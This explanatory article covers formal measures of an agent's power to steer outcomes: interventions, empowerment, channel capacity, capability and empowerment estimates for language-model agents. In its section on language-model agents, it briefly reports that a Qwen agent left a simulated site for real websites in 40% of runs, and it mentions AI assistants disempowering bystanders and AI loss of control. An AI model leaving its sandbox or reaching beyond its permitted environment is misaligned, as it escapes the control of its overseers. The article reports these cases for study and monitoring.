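# Measuring an agent's power to steer outcomes, as distinct from predicting them

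## What is the difference between steering an outcome and predicting it?

Predicting an outcome means saying how probable it is, while steering it means making it more or less probable by choosing one action over another. The two abilities often go together, because someone who knows how a machine works can usually operate it better. But neither guarantees the other. An astronomer can predict the next solar eclipse to the minute but can't make it happen sooner, and a guest who knows nothing about electricity can still darken a room by flicking a switch.

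The astronomer's forecast is a single number, the probability of the eclipse given what the astronomer knows. Measuring steering requires at least two numbers, the probability of the outcome if the agent does one thing and its probability if the agent does another. If these are equal, the agent's choice makes no difference to the outcome, however predictable it is. Researchers in artificial intelligence have based several formal measures on such comparisons. Most of them measure power, meaning what an agent could bring about from its current situation, whether or not it does.

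### Agents, actions and interventions

The usual setting for these measures comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, describes an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The chapter sets the boundary between agent and environment by what the agent controls, regardless of what it knows. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even a robot's motors or a person's muscles. An agent may therefore know everything about its environment and still face a hard problem, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve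 it.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An outcome is the state, or sequence of states, whose occurrence is in question.

The phrase "the probability of the outcome given the action" is ambiguous. It can mean the probability once someone has *seen* the agent act that way, or the probability if something *makes* the agent act that way, and the two can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example. One day in five, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work and to give her a migraine. Each has probability 0.9 on days with the deficiency and 0.1 on other days. Eating the banana has no effect on her migraines, but a colleague who sees what she eats can still predict them fairly well, because the banana is evidence of the deficiency.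 The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether Cheryl eats a banana. Her breakfast no longer depends on her potassium, so it no longer helps predict a migraine, and the probability of one is 0.26 whether or not she eats the banana (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). The coin toss is an intervention, which sets a variable while overriding its normal causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability under intervention as P(migraine | do(banana)), to distinguish it from the ordinary P(migraine | banana). Steering depends on the probability under intervention. Bananas predict Cheryl's migraines, but she cannot steer her migraines by eating or avoiding bananas, so giving them up because of the correlation would not help her.

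### Uncertainty in bits

Several measures of power use units from information theory, where entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable before anyone looks at it. Entropy is the sum, over all possible values, of each value's probability *p* times log₂(1/*p*). A fair coin has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

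Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the call, the listener's uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. After it, the listener is 90% sure of the result, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between coin and call is the difference, 0.531 bits. The coin and the call are equally informative about each other, so mutual information alone doesn't show which one influences the other. Two variables can also share information when neither affects the other, as with Cheryl's bananas and migraines.

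Entropy also limits how well anyone can forecast. If forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to what then happened, they can raise their average score by exaggerating. Someone who rightly puts the chance of rain at 0.8 would average 0.8 by announcing certainty, but only 0.68 by being honest. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes that incentive. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that logarithmic scoring also gives the same total whether one asks about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two. Under this rule, the best possible forecaster's average loss is exactly the entropy that remains once all the evidence is in.

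Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good forecasters who start from the same evidence tend towards the same probabilities, since there is one world to check them against, but that good steerers need not tend towards the same outcome. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and work for opposite results, so anyone grading their steering has to say first what each was steering towards. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that prediction and steering are harder to separate in practice, because good forecasts often take experiments, and experiments take planning. Measures of power mostly avoid having to specify the agent's actual goal by measuring what the agent could reach, whatever its goal.

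### Two buttons and two lamps

A small example shows how prediction differs from power. A panel has two buttons, one red and one blue, and two lamps in the same colors. The user presses one button, once, and exactly one lamp lights. The action is the choice of button, and the outcome is which lamp lights. Behind the panel, an electrician has connected the buttons to the lamps in one of five ways.

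| Wiring | P(red lamp \| red button) | P(blue lamp \| red button) | P(red lamp \| blue button) | P(blue lamp \| blue button) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the swapped panel, the user goes by the labels and so expects the red button to light the red lamp. On all five panels, nothing influences both the user's choice and the lamp, so there is no counterpart to Cheryl's potassium. The probabilities in the table therefore hold equally for an onlooker who sees a button pressed and for a user deciding which one to press.

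Once the user has pressed a button, an onlooker who knows the wiring can predict with certainty which lamp will light, on both the fixed panel and the reliable panel. But the user can choose between two lamps only on the reliable panel, because on the fixed panel the red lamp lights whatever the user does.

The difference appears when one reasons backwards from the lamp to the button. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) splits the loss of predictability between an agent and its environment into a forward part and a backward part. The forward part is the uncertainty about what happens next, given the agent's state and action. The backward part is large when many distinct causes lead to the same consequence. For a user who presses each button half the time, the panels compare as follows.

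| Wiring | Bits of uncertainty about the lamp, given the button | Bits of uncertainty about the button, given the lamp | Change in P(red lamp) from pressing red instead of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliable | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Noisy | 0.469 | 0.469 | +0.8 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The fixed panel has no forward uncertainty and one bit of backward uncertainty. Both buttons lead to a red lamp, so seeing red doesn't tell you which button the user pressed. The random panel is the least predictable of the five, yet it leaves the user just as powerless. So you can't tell how much power the user has from how predictable the panel is.

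The backward figures depend on the user's habits. If the user of the reliable panel always presses red, anyone who has watched for a week can predict which lamp will light before the user sits down. The mutual information between button and lamp is then zero, because neither ever varies. But the wiring has not changed, and if the user pressed blue tomorrow, the blue lamp would light. A measure of power therefore cannot be based only on the statistics of what an agent usually does. Empowerment, the best-known measure built on information theory, avoids this problem by taking the maximum mutual information over all possible ways of choosing the actions.

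An agent can also have control without knowledge. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that there are environments in which an agent has arbitrarily many bits of control but learns nothing about a hidden variable. It gives the example of a robot that operates a light switch without learning the state of a latch.

### Predicting and deciding

Philosophers draw the same contrast from the first-person point of view. Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) compares a player who expects to lose a match with one who means to throw it. Both believe they will lose, but they reach that belief by answering different questions. The first player settles *whether I will lose* with evidence, such as the opponent's record, while the second settles *whether to lose* with whatever seems to favor losing. No amount of evidence on the first question answers the second. Hieronymi also imagines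 neuroscientists who can control a volunteer's thoughts through a chip in the volunteer's brain. They announce that the volunteer will take a walk at lunchtime, and the volunteer believes them and confidently predicts the walk. But for the volunteer to walk intentionally, the chip must still produce a decision to walk, because the prediction alone doesn't cause the walk.

She then distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness that no decision of theirs will alter. The illness, like the lamp on the random panel, is uncertain even though the person can't affect it. Someone else may be quite certain of accepting a job, because they know what they care about and how they will reason when the offer comes. It would still be absurd for them to wait to see whether they take the job, because the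 outcome depends entirely on their decision, like the lamp of the user who always presses red on the reliable panel.

Not everyone accepts that certainty is so easily compatible with choice. Wolfgang Spohn introduced, and Isaac Levi developed, the argument that "deliberation crowds out prediction". White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, explains it with someone who is deciding whether to get out of bed and thinks they will probably stay there. If they treat that forecast as a reason to get up, and do get up, they undermine the probability they relied on. Treating it as a reason to stay in bed makes no more sense, since whether it comes true is up to them. White thinks the argument is sound but narrow. It shows that a forecast of a choice is useless as a reason when making that same choice. Forecasts of later choices can be good reasons, as when someone puts off phoning their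 mother because they expect to say something cruel once she answers. The argument also doesn't apply to an onlooker, who may forecast very accurately what the person in bed will do without taking away their ability to get up.

On White's account, an action is "up to you" only if no obstacle or compulsion stands in the way and you know, or are in a position to know, what doing it involves. Someone who knows no German can physically make the sounds of a German compliment to the cook, but paying the compliment is not, in the ordinary sense, one of their options. Knowledge matters to power in the same way. On the swapped panel, one button would light the red lamp, but the user is wrong about which one. Whether this user *can* light the lamp depends on whether "can" means that some available action would do it or that the user knows which action would. An attentive user would learn the difference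 from one press, but in a harder environment the user might never learn which action works.

*Active Inference* (2026) similarly distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has. The two are equal on the swapped panel, because the user correctly believes that they can choose any of the lamps and is wrong only about the mapping. According to the paper, the ideal quantity to measure would be a third one, what the agent can actually do, but the paper has no operational definition of it and uses quantities that can be computed.

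### Power, steering and intention

Suppose a user wants the red lamp to light and presses the red button. On the reliable panel, the user has power over the lamp, uses it, and gets the outcome they intended. On the swapped panel, the user has just as much power and steers the outcome just as much, because pressing red guarantees that the blue lamp lights and pressing the other button would have prevented it. But the user did not intend that outcome. On the fixed panel, the red lamp lights as the user wanted, but the user had no power over it and did not steer the outcome.

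A logbook that recorded only buttons and lamps would have the same entry, "red button, red lamp", for the fixed panel and the reliable one. The entry would also be the same for a visitor who leaned on the reliable panel by accident. That visitor had power over the lamp and made a difference to it without intending to.

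## How much can actions change what happens next?

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what the agent later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they wanted to measure how good a situation is for an organism before it has any particular task. Their examples are sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account, all of which give the organism more options. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) adds the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

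The definition takes a sequence of *n* actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and the sensor reading S that follows the last of them:

empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

Here I is mutual information, and p is a probability distribution over whole sequences of actions. The calculation disregards how the agent behaves. Klyubin and his co-authors compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, its body. A random source independent of everything else chooses the actions instead. The choice is then an intervention, like the coin toss over Cheryl's breakfast, so the sensor reading can correlate with the actions only if the actions influence it.

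### Channel capacity

The formula comes from communication engineering. A channel is anything that takes an input and returns an output with probabilities that depend on the input, such as a crackling telephone line. The amount of information that gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each input, since a sender who always transmits the same symbol conveys nothing. The channel's capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output that the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each input. With long enough coded messages, a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity and make errors as rare as they like. In empowerment, the actions are the input, the environment is the channel, and the sensor reading is the output.

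The panel with two buttons and two lamps is a small channel. On the fixed panel the lamp never varies, and on the random panel it varies independently of the button, so in both cases the lamp carries no information about which button the user pressed. On the reliable panel the lamp reveals which button was pressed, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the user's choice, which is at most 1 bit. The swapped panel gives the same figure, because a blue lamp always means the user pressed the red button. The noisy panel has the same error rate as the caller who gets one coin toss in ten wrong, so its capacity is also 0.531 bits.

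| Wiring | Empowerment (bits) | Equivalent number of fully reliable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 1 |
| Reliable | 1 | 2 |
| Noisy | 0.531 | 1.44 |
| Random | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | 1 | 2 |

The last column is 2 raised to the power of the empowerment. The noisy panel gives users the lamp they want nine times in ten but has only slightly more than half the empowerment of the reliable panel, so empowerment in bits is a poor guide to the success rate.

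### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Pressing each button half the time works best on all of these panels, though on the fixed and random panels any other proportion works equally well. In most environments the best proportions are not obvious. Suppose the red button always lights the red lamp, but the blue button has a worn contact and lights the blue lamp only half the time and the red lamp otherwise. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published a method for finding the best proportions in such cases in 1972. Salge and colleagues describe the method in five steps.

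1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting values also work, provided none is zero, because the later steps only multiply and could never raise a zero. Here each button starts at 0.5.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurs overall under these probabilities. The red lamp lights with probability 0.75 and the blue lamp with probability 0.25.
3. Score each action by how far its own outcomes depart from the overall pattern. The score is the sum, over outcomes *s*, of p(*s* | action) × log₂[p(*s* | action) / p(*s*)]. The red button scores 0.415 bits and the blue button 0.208.
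4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 raised to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Red rises to 0.536 and blue falls to 0.464.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop when the average score, weighted by the actions' probabilities, no longer changes appreciably.

That average is the current estimate of the capacity. It is 0.311 bits in the first round and 0.317 in the second, and it converges to 0.322, with the user pressing blue 40% of the time. Both buttons then have the same score, so shifting probability from one to the other does not raise the estimate. The highest score in any round is an upper limit on the capacity, so after one round the capacity must lie between 0.311 and 0.415 bits.

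Mutual information is a concave function of the action probabilities, so the method can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one, though several sets of probabilities may share that maximum. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each state can be solved separately, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the value of a state depends on the values of its neighbours.

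### Counting reachable outcomes

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, the calculation only requires counting the reachable outcomes. Knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. This entropy is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number.

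If an agent on a large square grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, it has 25 possible two-move sequences. Many end on the same square, so it can reach only 13 squares, and its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In a corner, with walls on two sides, it can reach only 6 squares, which gives 2.58 bits. If it is walled in on all sides, its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues regard as equivalent to the agent's death.

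Outcomes add to empowerment only if the agent can tell them apart with its sensor. If the agent in the open could sense its column but not its row, the 13 squares would give only 5 different sensor readings, and its empowerment would be 2.32 bits.

### A score for a situation

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the distribution that attains the maximum as "a device for scoring the state". It is not a forecast of what the agent will do, so the owner of the panel with the worn contact isn't expected to press blue 40% of the time. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment. The capacity is the same whichever controller is installed, although a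 particular controller may use less than all of it.

Even an agent that seeks empowerment uses one set of actions to measure it and another to move. For each state it could move to, the agent calculates how much information random actions, drawn from a well-chosen distribution, would carry about the states that follow. It then moves to the state with the highest score, without performing any of the random actions. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) calls these two uses of actions probing and acting, and proposes a controller that would use one distribution for both.

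### Choices that change the number

An agent's empowerment in a given place depends on choices made in computing it, namely how far ahead to look, what the sensor registers, what the agent knows at the start, and whether it may react along the way.

Measuring empowerment over a short horizon misses options that take time to reach. Klyubin and colleagues describe a predator whose short-term empowerment falls as it spends energy on a chase, but whose long-term empowerment rises if it eats. A very long horizon can make good positions indistinguishable from bad ones. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) mapped the empowerment of every square in a small maze. At 32 steps the map was almost flat, because the agent could get nearly anywhere from nearly everywhere. To address this, they add up the empowerment at many horizons and give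 the longer ones less weight.

Early work on empowerment let the sensor register the entire state of the world, according to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). Empowerment then measures influence over the whole world, including parts that are irrelevant to any goal. A narrower sensor restricts the measure to influence the agent can perceive. Klyubin and his co-authors also used empowerment to design sensors. They simulated an agent near a source whose signal weakened with distance, and used an evolutionary algorithm to arrange up to 20 detectors so as to maximise four-step empowerment. Within 11 squares of the source, the best detectors formed a cluster, which recorded roughly where the agent was. From 12 squares outwards, they formed an arc, which recorded only the direction of the source.

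Empowerment can depend on what the agent knows about its situation. Suppose the electrician tosses a coin every morning and wires the panel as either reliable or swapped. A user who knows the result has 1 bit of empowerment whichever way the coin fell. For a user who doesn't know, each button lights each lamp half the time, as with the random panel, so empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment with some knowledge of the situation is never lower than with none and never higher than with complete knowledge.

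Klyubin and his co-authors measured the empowerment of a robot dog that lay on a desk, tilted its head to random angles and measured distances with an infrared sensor. From time to time they put a book in front of it. Depending on how finely they divided the tilts and distances, the robot's empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits without knowing whether the book was there, and between 0.61 and 2.15 bits with that knowledge. They then searched for the two-state memory, fed only with the robot's actions and readings, that would raise empowerment the most. Where knowing about the book raised empowerment noticeably, the best memories recovered most of the gain, so the robot could in effect detect the book by how it changed the results of the robot's movements.

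The original definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without observing the results. Suppose the user of the coin-wired panel presses twice, and the outcome is the lamp that lights on the second press. For any pair of presses fixed in advance, that lamp is red half the time, so open-loop empowerment is zero. A user who sees which lamp lights first learns the wiring and can then choose which lamp lights second, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses the closed-loop measure. It replaces single actions with "skills", each of which selects a whole policy that can react to events, and measures empowerment as the mutual information between the skill and a later state.

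If one stays with individual actions, feedback creates a difficulty. Suppose someone at the random panel presses a button at random, sees which lamp lights, and then presses the button of that colour. The two presses and the two lamps now share 1 bit of information, but only because the second press copies the first lamp. The user still controls nothing. James Massey's directed information, which he introduced in 1990, counts only the flow from actions to later observations:

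I(A → S) = the sum, over steps *i*, of I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the current observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. For the copying user, both terms are zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about plasticity, the influence of observations on an agent's actions, but it also restates a conservation law for this quantity. Under this law, the flow from actions to observations and the flow from observations to actions add up to the total mutual information. The copying user's 1 bit therefore flows entirely from lamp to button.

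Philippe Capdepuy defined empowerment for agents that react as the maximum directed information over all policies that may depend on past observations, and showed in an example that feedback can raise empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that when the outcome is the whole history of states, the closed-loop value is never smaller than the open-loop one. Salge and his co-authors expected the difference to be small in most settings and the extra computation to be considerable. The difference matters in cases like the coin-wired panel, where the agent learns from an early action what its later actions will do.

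### What the environment allows and what the agent knows

All these calculations use the probability of each outcome given each action, and the result depends on whether those probabilities are the environment's true ones or the agent's beliefs. *Active Inference* calls the capacity objective empowerment in the first case and subjective empowerment in the second. Someone who mistakes the random panel for the reliable one has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit and an objective empowerment of zero. Someone who makes the opposite mistake has a subjective empowerment of zero and an objective empowerment of 1 bit, and may never press anything.

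The paper illustrates the role of knowledge with a T-shaped maze. One arm, chosen at random, holds cheese, and the other delivers a shock. The agent can go left, right, or down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. Both arms are traps, so an agent that enters one keeps seeing whatever it found there. At the start, left and right look the same to the agent because each offers cheese or a shock with equal probability. It therefore has two distinguishable options, entering an arm or visiting the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. In a trap, its empowerment is zero. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different and predictable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

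The agent's beliefs in this example match the true probabilities, so at the cue it learns something it didn't know rather than correcting a mistaken belief. An onlooker who already knew where the cheese was would have computed 1.585 bits at the start. The result also depends on what the agent senses. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so left and right are distinguishable immediately and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

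In the paper, "true empowerment" means what the agent can actually do. Ignorance is fairly easy to account for by averaging over the possibilities the agent can't tell apart, as with the coin-wired panel. False belief is harder to account for. On the swapped panel, both calculations give 1 bit because neither compares the lamp the user expects with the lamp that lights.

The maze-experiment paper distinguishes potential empowerment, which assumes that the agent is free to choose anything, from actual empowerment, which covers only what its preferences leave open. In an example taken from Polani, a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere but will certainly shoot. Similarly, an agent that always wants cheese only ever does one thing, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout the maze. Actual empowerment is therefore a poor measure of power, since the agent that most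 reliably gets the cheese scores zero.

### Balancing a pole

In the best-known demonstration of empowerment, reported in 2008, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top, a standard test problem in control engineering. The cart weighed 1 kg, and the pole weighed 0.1 kg and was 1 m long. At each step the agent pushed the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Engineers normally give the controller the explicit goal of keeping the pole upright, but this agent had no explicit goal.

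The empowerment of a state was computed from all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes. The sensor reading was the angle of the pole after the tenth push, sorted into 101 equal bins. Because the system is very sensitive to its starting point, every sequence was run from 625 slightly different versions of each starting state. The resulting angles gave the probability of each angle given each sequence, and Blahut's algorithm then found the capacity to within 0.0001 bits.

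With the cart and pole at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole stood upright. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero because the pole would fall whatever the agent did. When the pole's speed also varied, some states scored slightly higher than the upright one, by up to 0.07 bits. In these states the pole leaned to one side but was already swinging back towards the vertical.

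They then built a controller that worked out the next state for each of the two possible pushes, calculated that state's ten-step empowerment, and chose the push with the higher score. The controller balanced the pole, even though nothing in it referred to balancing and it looked no more than eleven steps ahead. It never settled in the leaning states with slightly higher empowerment, because no sequence of pushes can bring the system into them and keep it running.

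The result shows that keeping options open can produce useful behaviour without a goal. The behaviour also depended on the designers' choice to make the pole's angle the only thing the sensor registered. If the sensor had registered the cart's position instead, a fallen pole would probably have reduced the agent's empowerment only slightly, because the cart can roll either way. The paper also describes a task at which the method would fail, making the pole drop to the right. An agent that maximises empowerment would avoid dropping the pole because it couldn't raise it again, although keeping it upright would leave the agent well placed to drop it if asked. The controller also needed a model of the cart in which it could return to the same state and try each sequence again, and few real agents have such a model.

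### Estimating empowerment when states cannot be listed

The pole-balancing calculation worked because there were only 1,024 sequences and 101 readings. A robot with a camera has far too many of both for this calculation, so researchers estimate empowerment instead.

One approach trains a second model to guess the action from its result. The better the guesses, the more information the action must have carried into the result. In symbols, for any guesser that assigns probability q(a | s) to action *a* after seeing result *s*,

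I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + the average of log₂ q(a | s)

where H(A) is the entropy of the actions. On the noisy panel, with each button pressed half the time, a guesser who puts 0.9 on the matching button attains the true value of 0.531 bits. An overcautious guesser who puts only 0.7 on it gets 0.363. This is a variational bound: no guesser can overshoot, so improving the guesser brings the estimate closer to the truth from below. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende used one in 2015 to make empowerment a reward for learning agents.

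Estimates can also be too low because the actions come from an agent's ordinary behaviour instead of the distribution that maximises mutual information. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the mutual information under the agent's current policy "on-policy empowerment" and notes that it never exceeds the true capacity. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), which works from recorded data, also distinguishes the influence of a single action from that of a skill sustained over many steps.

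A second approach suits machines whose state changes smoothly. Near the current state, an action's effect is roughly proportional to its size, with some noise added. If the noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the capacity is exactly the sum of ½ log₂(1 + *p*/*N*) bits over the independent control signals. Here *N* is a signal's noise relative to its effect, and *p* is its share of a limited budget of effort, measured as the average square of the signal. The best way to divide the budget is called water-filling, because it works like pouring water into a tank whose floor is higher under the noisier signals. Each signal's share is the depth of water above its floor. For a small craft with two thrusters, with relative noise of 1 and 4, a budget of 2 fills the tank to level 3. The first thruster gets the whole budget, and the capacity is ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits. A budget of 5 fills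 the tank to level 5, so the first thruster gets 4, the second gets 1, and the capacity is 1.32 bits.

Without noise, the formula can give an infinite capacity, because an agent that could set a continuous quantity with perfect precision could encode unlimited information in its decimal places. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) therefore replaces capacity with the logarithm of the volume of states that the agent can reach without a collision, estimated from sampled trajectories. Daubt and Redder trained simulated drones to fly past obstacles, and multiplied the usual reward for nearing the target by a term based on this volume. Across 100 layouts, the most cautious version reached the target 99% of the time and took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle, compared with 82% and 6.56 seconds for a drone trained with the usual reward alone.

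### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models act by writing text, and they observe web pages and error messages. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates how much influence such agents have. The paper's program converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then learns to tell the observation that actually came later apart from decoys taken from other runs. It does this once using only the current observation and once using the action as well. The difference between the two scores indicates how much the action affected what came later.

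The paper calls this quantity effective empowerment. It is an average over the agent's own behaviour, with no maximisation, so it measures the influence the agent exercised rather than the influence it could have had. An agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero. In the experiments, the agents' goals varied between runs and the estimator had no access to them, so the same state could lead to different actions.

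Estimates of an agent's influence were tested in two text-based puzzles, a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi, where disks are moved between rods. Both were small enough to calculate the exact values by counting. The estimates ranked states in a similar order to the exact values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the same positions were described in different words, the error in the grid was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for a method that counted each wording as a separate state. Agents told to reason step by step had more influence than agents that answered directly. The difference was 0.19 versus 0.01 bits in the grid and 0.29 versus 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

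The same paper also reports tests of four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four areas, models with higher effective empowerment also earned higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth area, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, possibly because the difficulty was in reasoning about prices rather than finding pages. Across all sixteen combinations of model and area, the correlation was a modest 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse.

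In another test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an artefact of the estimator. Logging in earned no reward, so the estimator had picked out a step that opened up many further actions without being given a list of steps to look for. The paper suggests using the estimator to monitor agents that gain access to restricted systems.

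High scores did not always mean useful control. A version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, did badly at tasks on a simulated copy of Reddit but still scored well, because it left the simulation for real websites in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the smallest models scored highest because they invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message.

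## Which outcomes can an agent bring about, and how reliably?

The simplest way to measure someone's options is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (2016, first published in 1990) showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must rank menus by the number of options on them. The axioms are that all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, that two options offer more freedom than either one alone, and that adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting rule naive.

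The computer scientists Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques used the same rule in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). They trained a program to help another agent, whose goals it did not know, by trying to increase that agent's choice. For instance, the program could stand on a switch that held a door open. One of their definitions of choice is the number of states the agent has any chance of reaching within a given number of steps. As they point out, this ignores the probabilities, so a state that the agent reaches once in a hundred tries counts as much as a certain one. For a user who sometimes presses each button, the count is 1 on the fixed panel and 2 on the other four, so the random panel scores as high as the reliable one.

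### Three kinds of likelihood

The obvious fix is to weight each option by its likelihood. To measure how reliably the agent controls the outcome, that likelihood must be the chance that the agent attains the option when it tries, not the chance that the agent wants the option or that the option happens anyway.

The philosopher Nicolas Côté measures freedom by the chance of success. A review of his work, *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), gives his example of Resolute Regina and Weak-Willed Willy, who can both spend their evenings on job applications, logic problems, essays or drinks with friends. Regina does whatever she resolves to do, while Willy resolves to work and nearly always ends up drinking. Simply counting options gives them four each. Côté grades each option from 0 to 1 by the person's chance of choosing it if they intend to, then adds up the grades. If Willy manages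 each kind of work one time in five, his total is 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6 and Regina's is 4. If his friends left town and he then worked whenever he meant to, he would have one fewer option but his total would rise to 3.

Weighting each outcome by how likely the agent is to want it measures the agent's average chance of being satisfied, not its influence. Suppose a user wants the red lamp nine times in ten. The fixed panel, which always lights the red lamp, then satisfies the user 90% of the time, as does the noisy panel, even though the fixed panel gives the user no influence. The average is useful for an assistant whose job is to please someone, but it can be high because the person happens to want what they would have got anyway.

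Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried weighting states by how often they occur. Their "entropic choice" is the entropy of the agent's future state under its usual policy. If the user presses each button half the time, entropic choice is 1 bit on both the random panel and the reliable one, because the two lamps light equally often on either panel. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that subtracting the entropy that remains once the actions are known gives the mutual information between actions and states, which is zero on the random panel.

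*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people who want the sun to rise do not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Other agents can also make an outcome available. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a bystander whose actions lose their influence because of what an AI assistant does for someone else. The same states may still be reachable through the assistant or outside forces, so counting reachable states would not reveal the bystander's loss of influence.

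### Capability

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) build a measure of a person's power from the chance that the person achieves a goal when they try. They want AI systems to preserve and increase people's power without guessing what any particular person wants. The AI system therefore considers a long list of possible goals and estimates how well the person would do at each.

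A goal is a set of states, namely those in which the person has what they want. The calculation also needs a model of the person's behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in each state for someone pursuing that goal. The capability C(s, g) of a person in state *s* to attain goal *g* is then

- 1, if *s* already belongs to *g*;
- 0, if everything ends in *s* and *s* does not belong to *g*;
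- γ times the average capability of the next state, in all other cases.

The average uses the probabilities that result when the person pursues *g* and everyone else, including the AI system, behaves as the model predicts. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success count for less.

Suppose someone has an 80% chance of catching a train and, if they miss it, a 50% chance of catching the last one. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, their capability after missing the first train is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Their capability at the start is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.801. Without the discount, it would be 0.9, the probability of catching one of the two trains.

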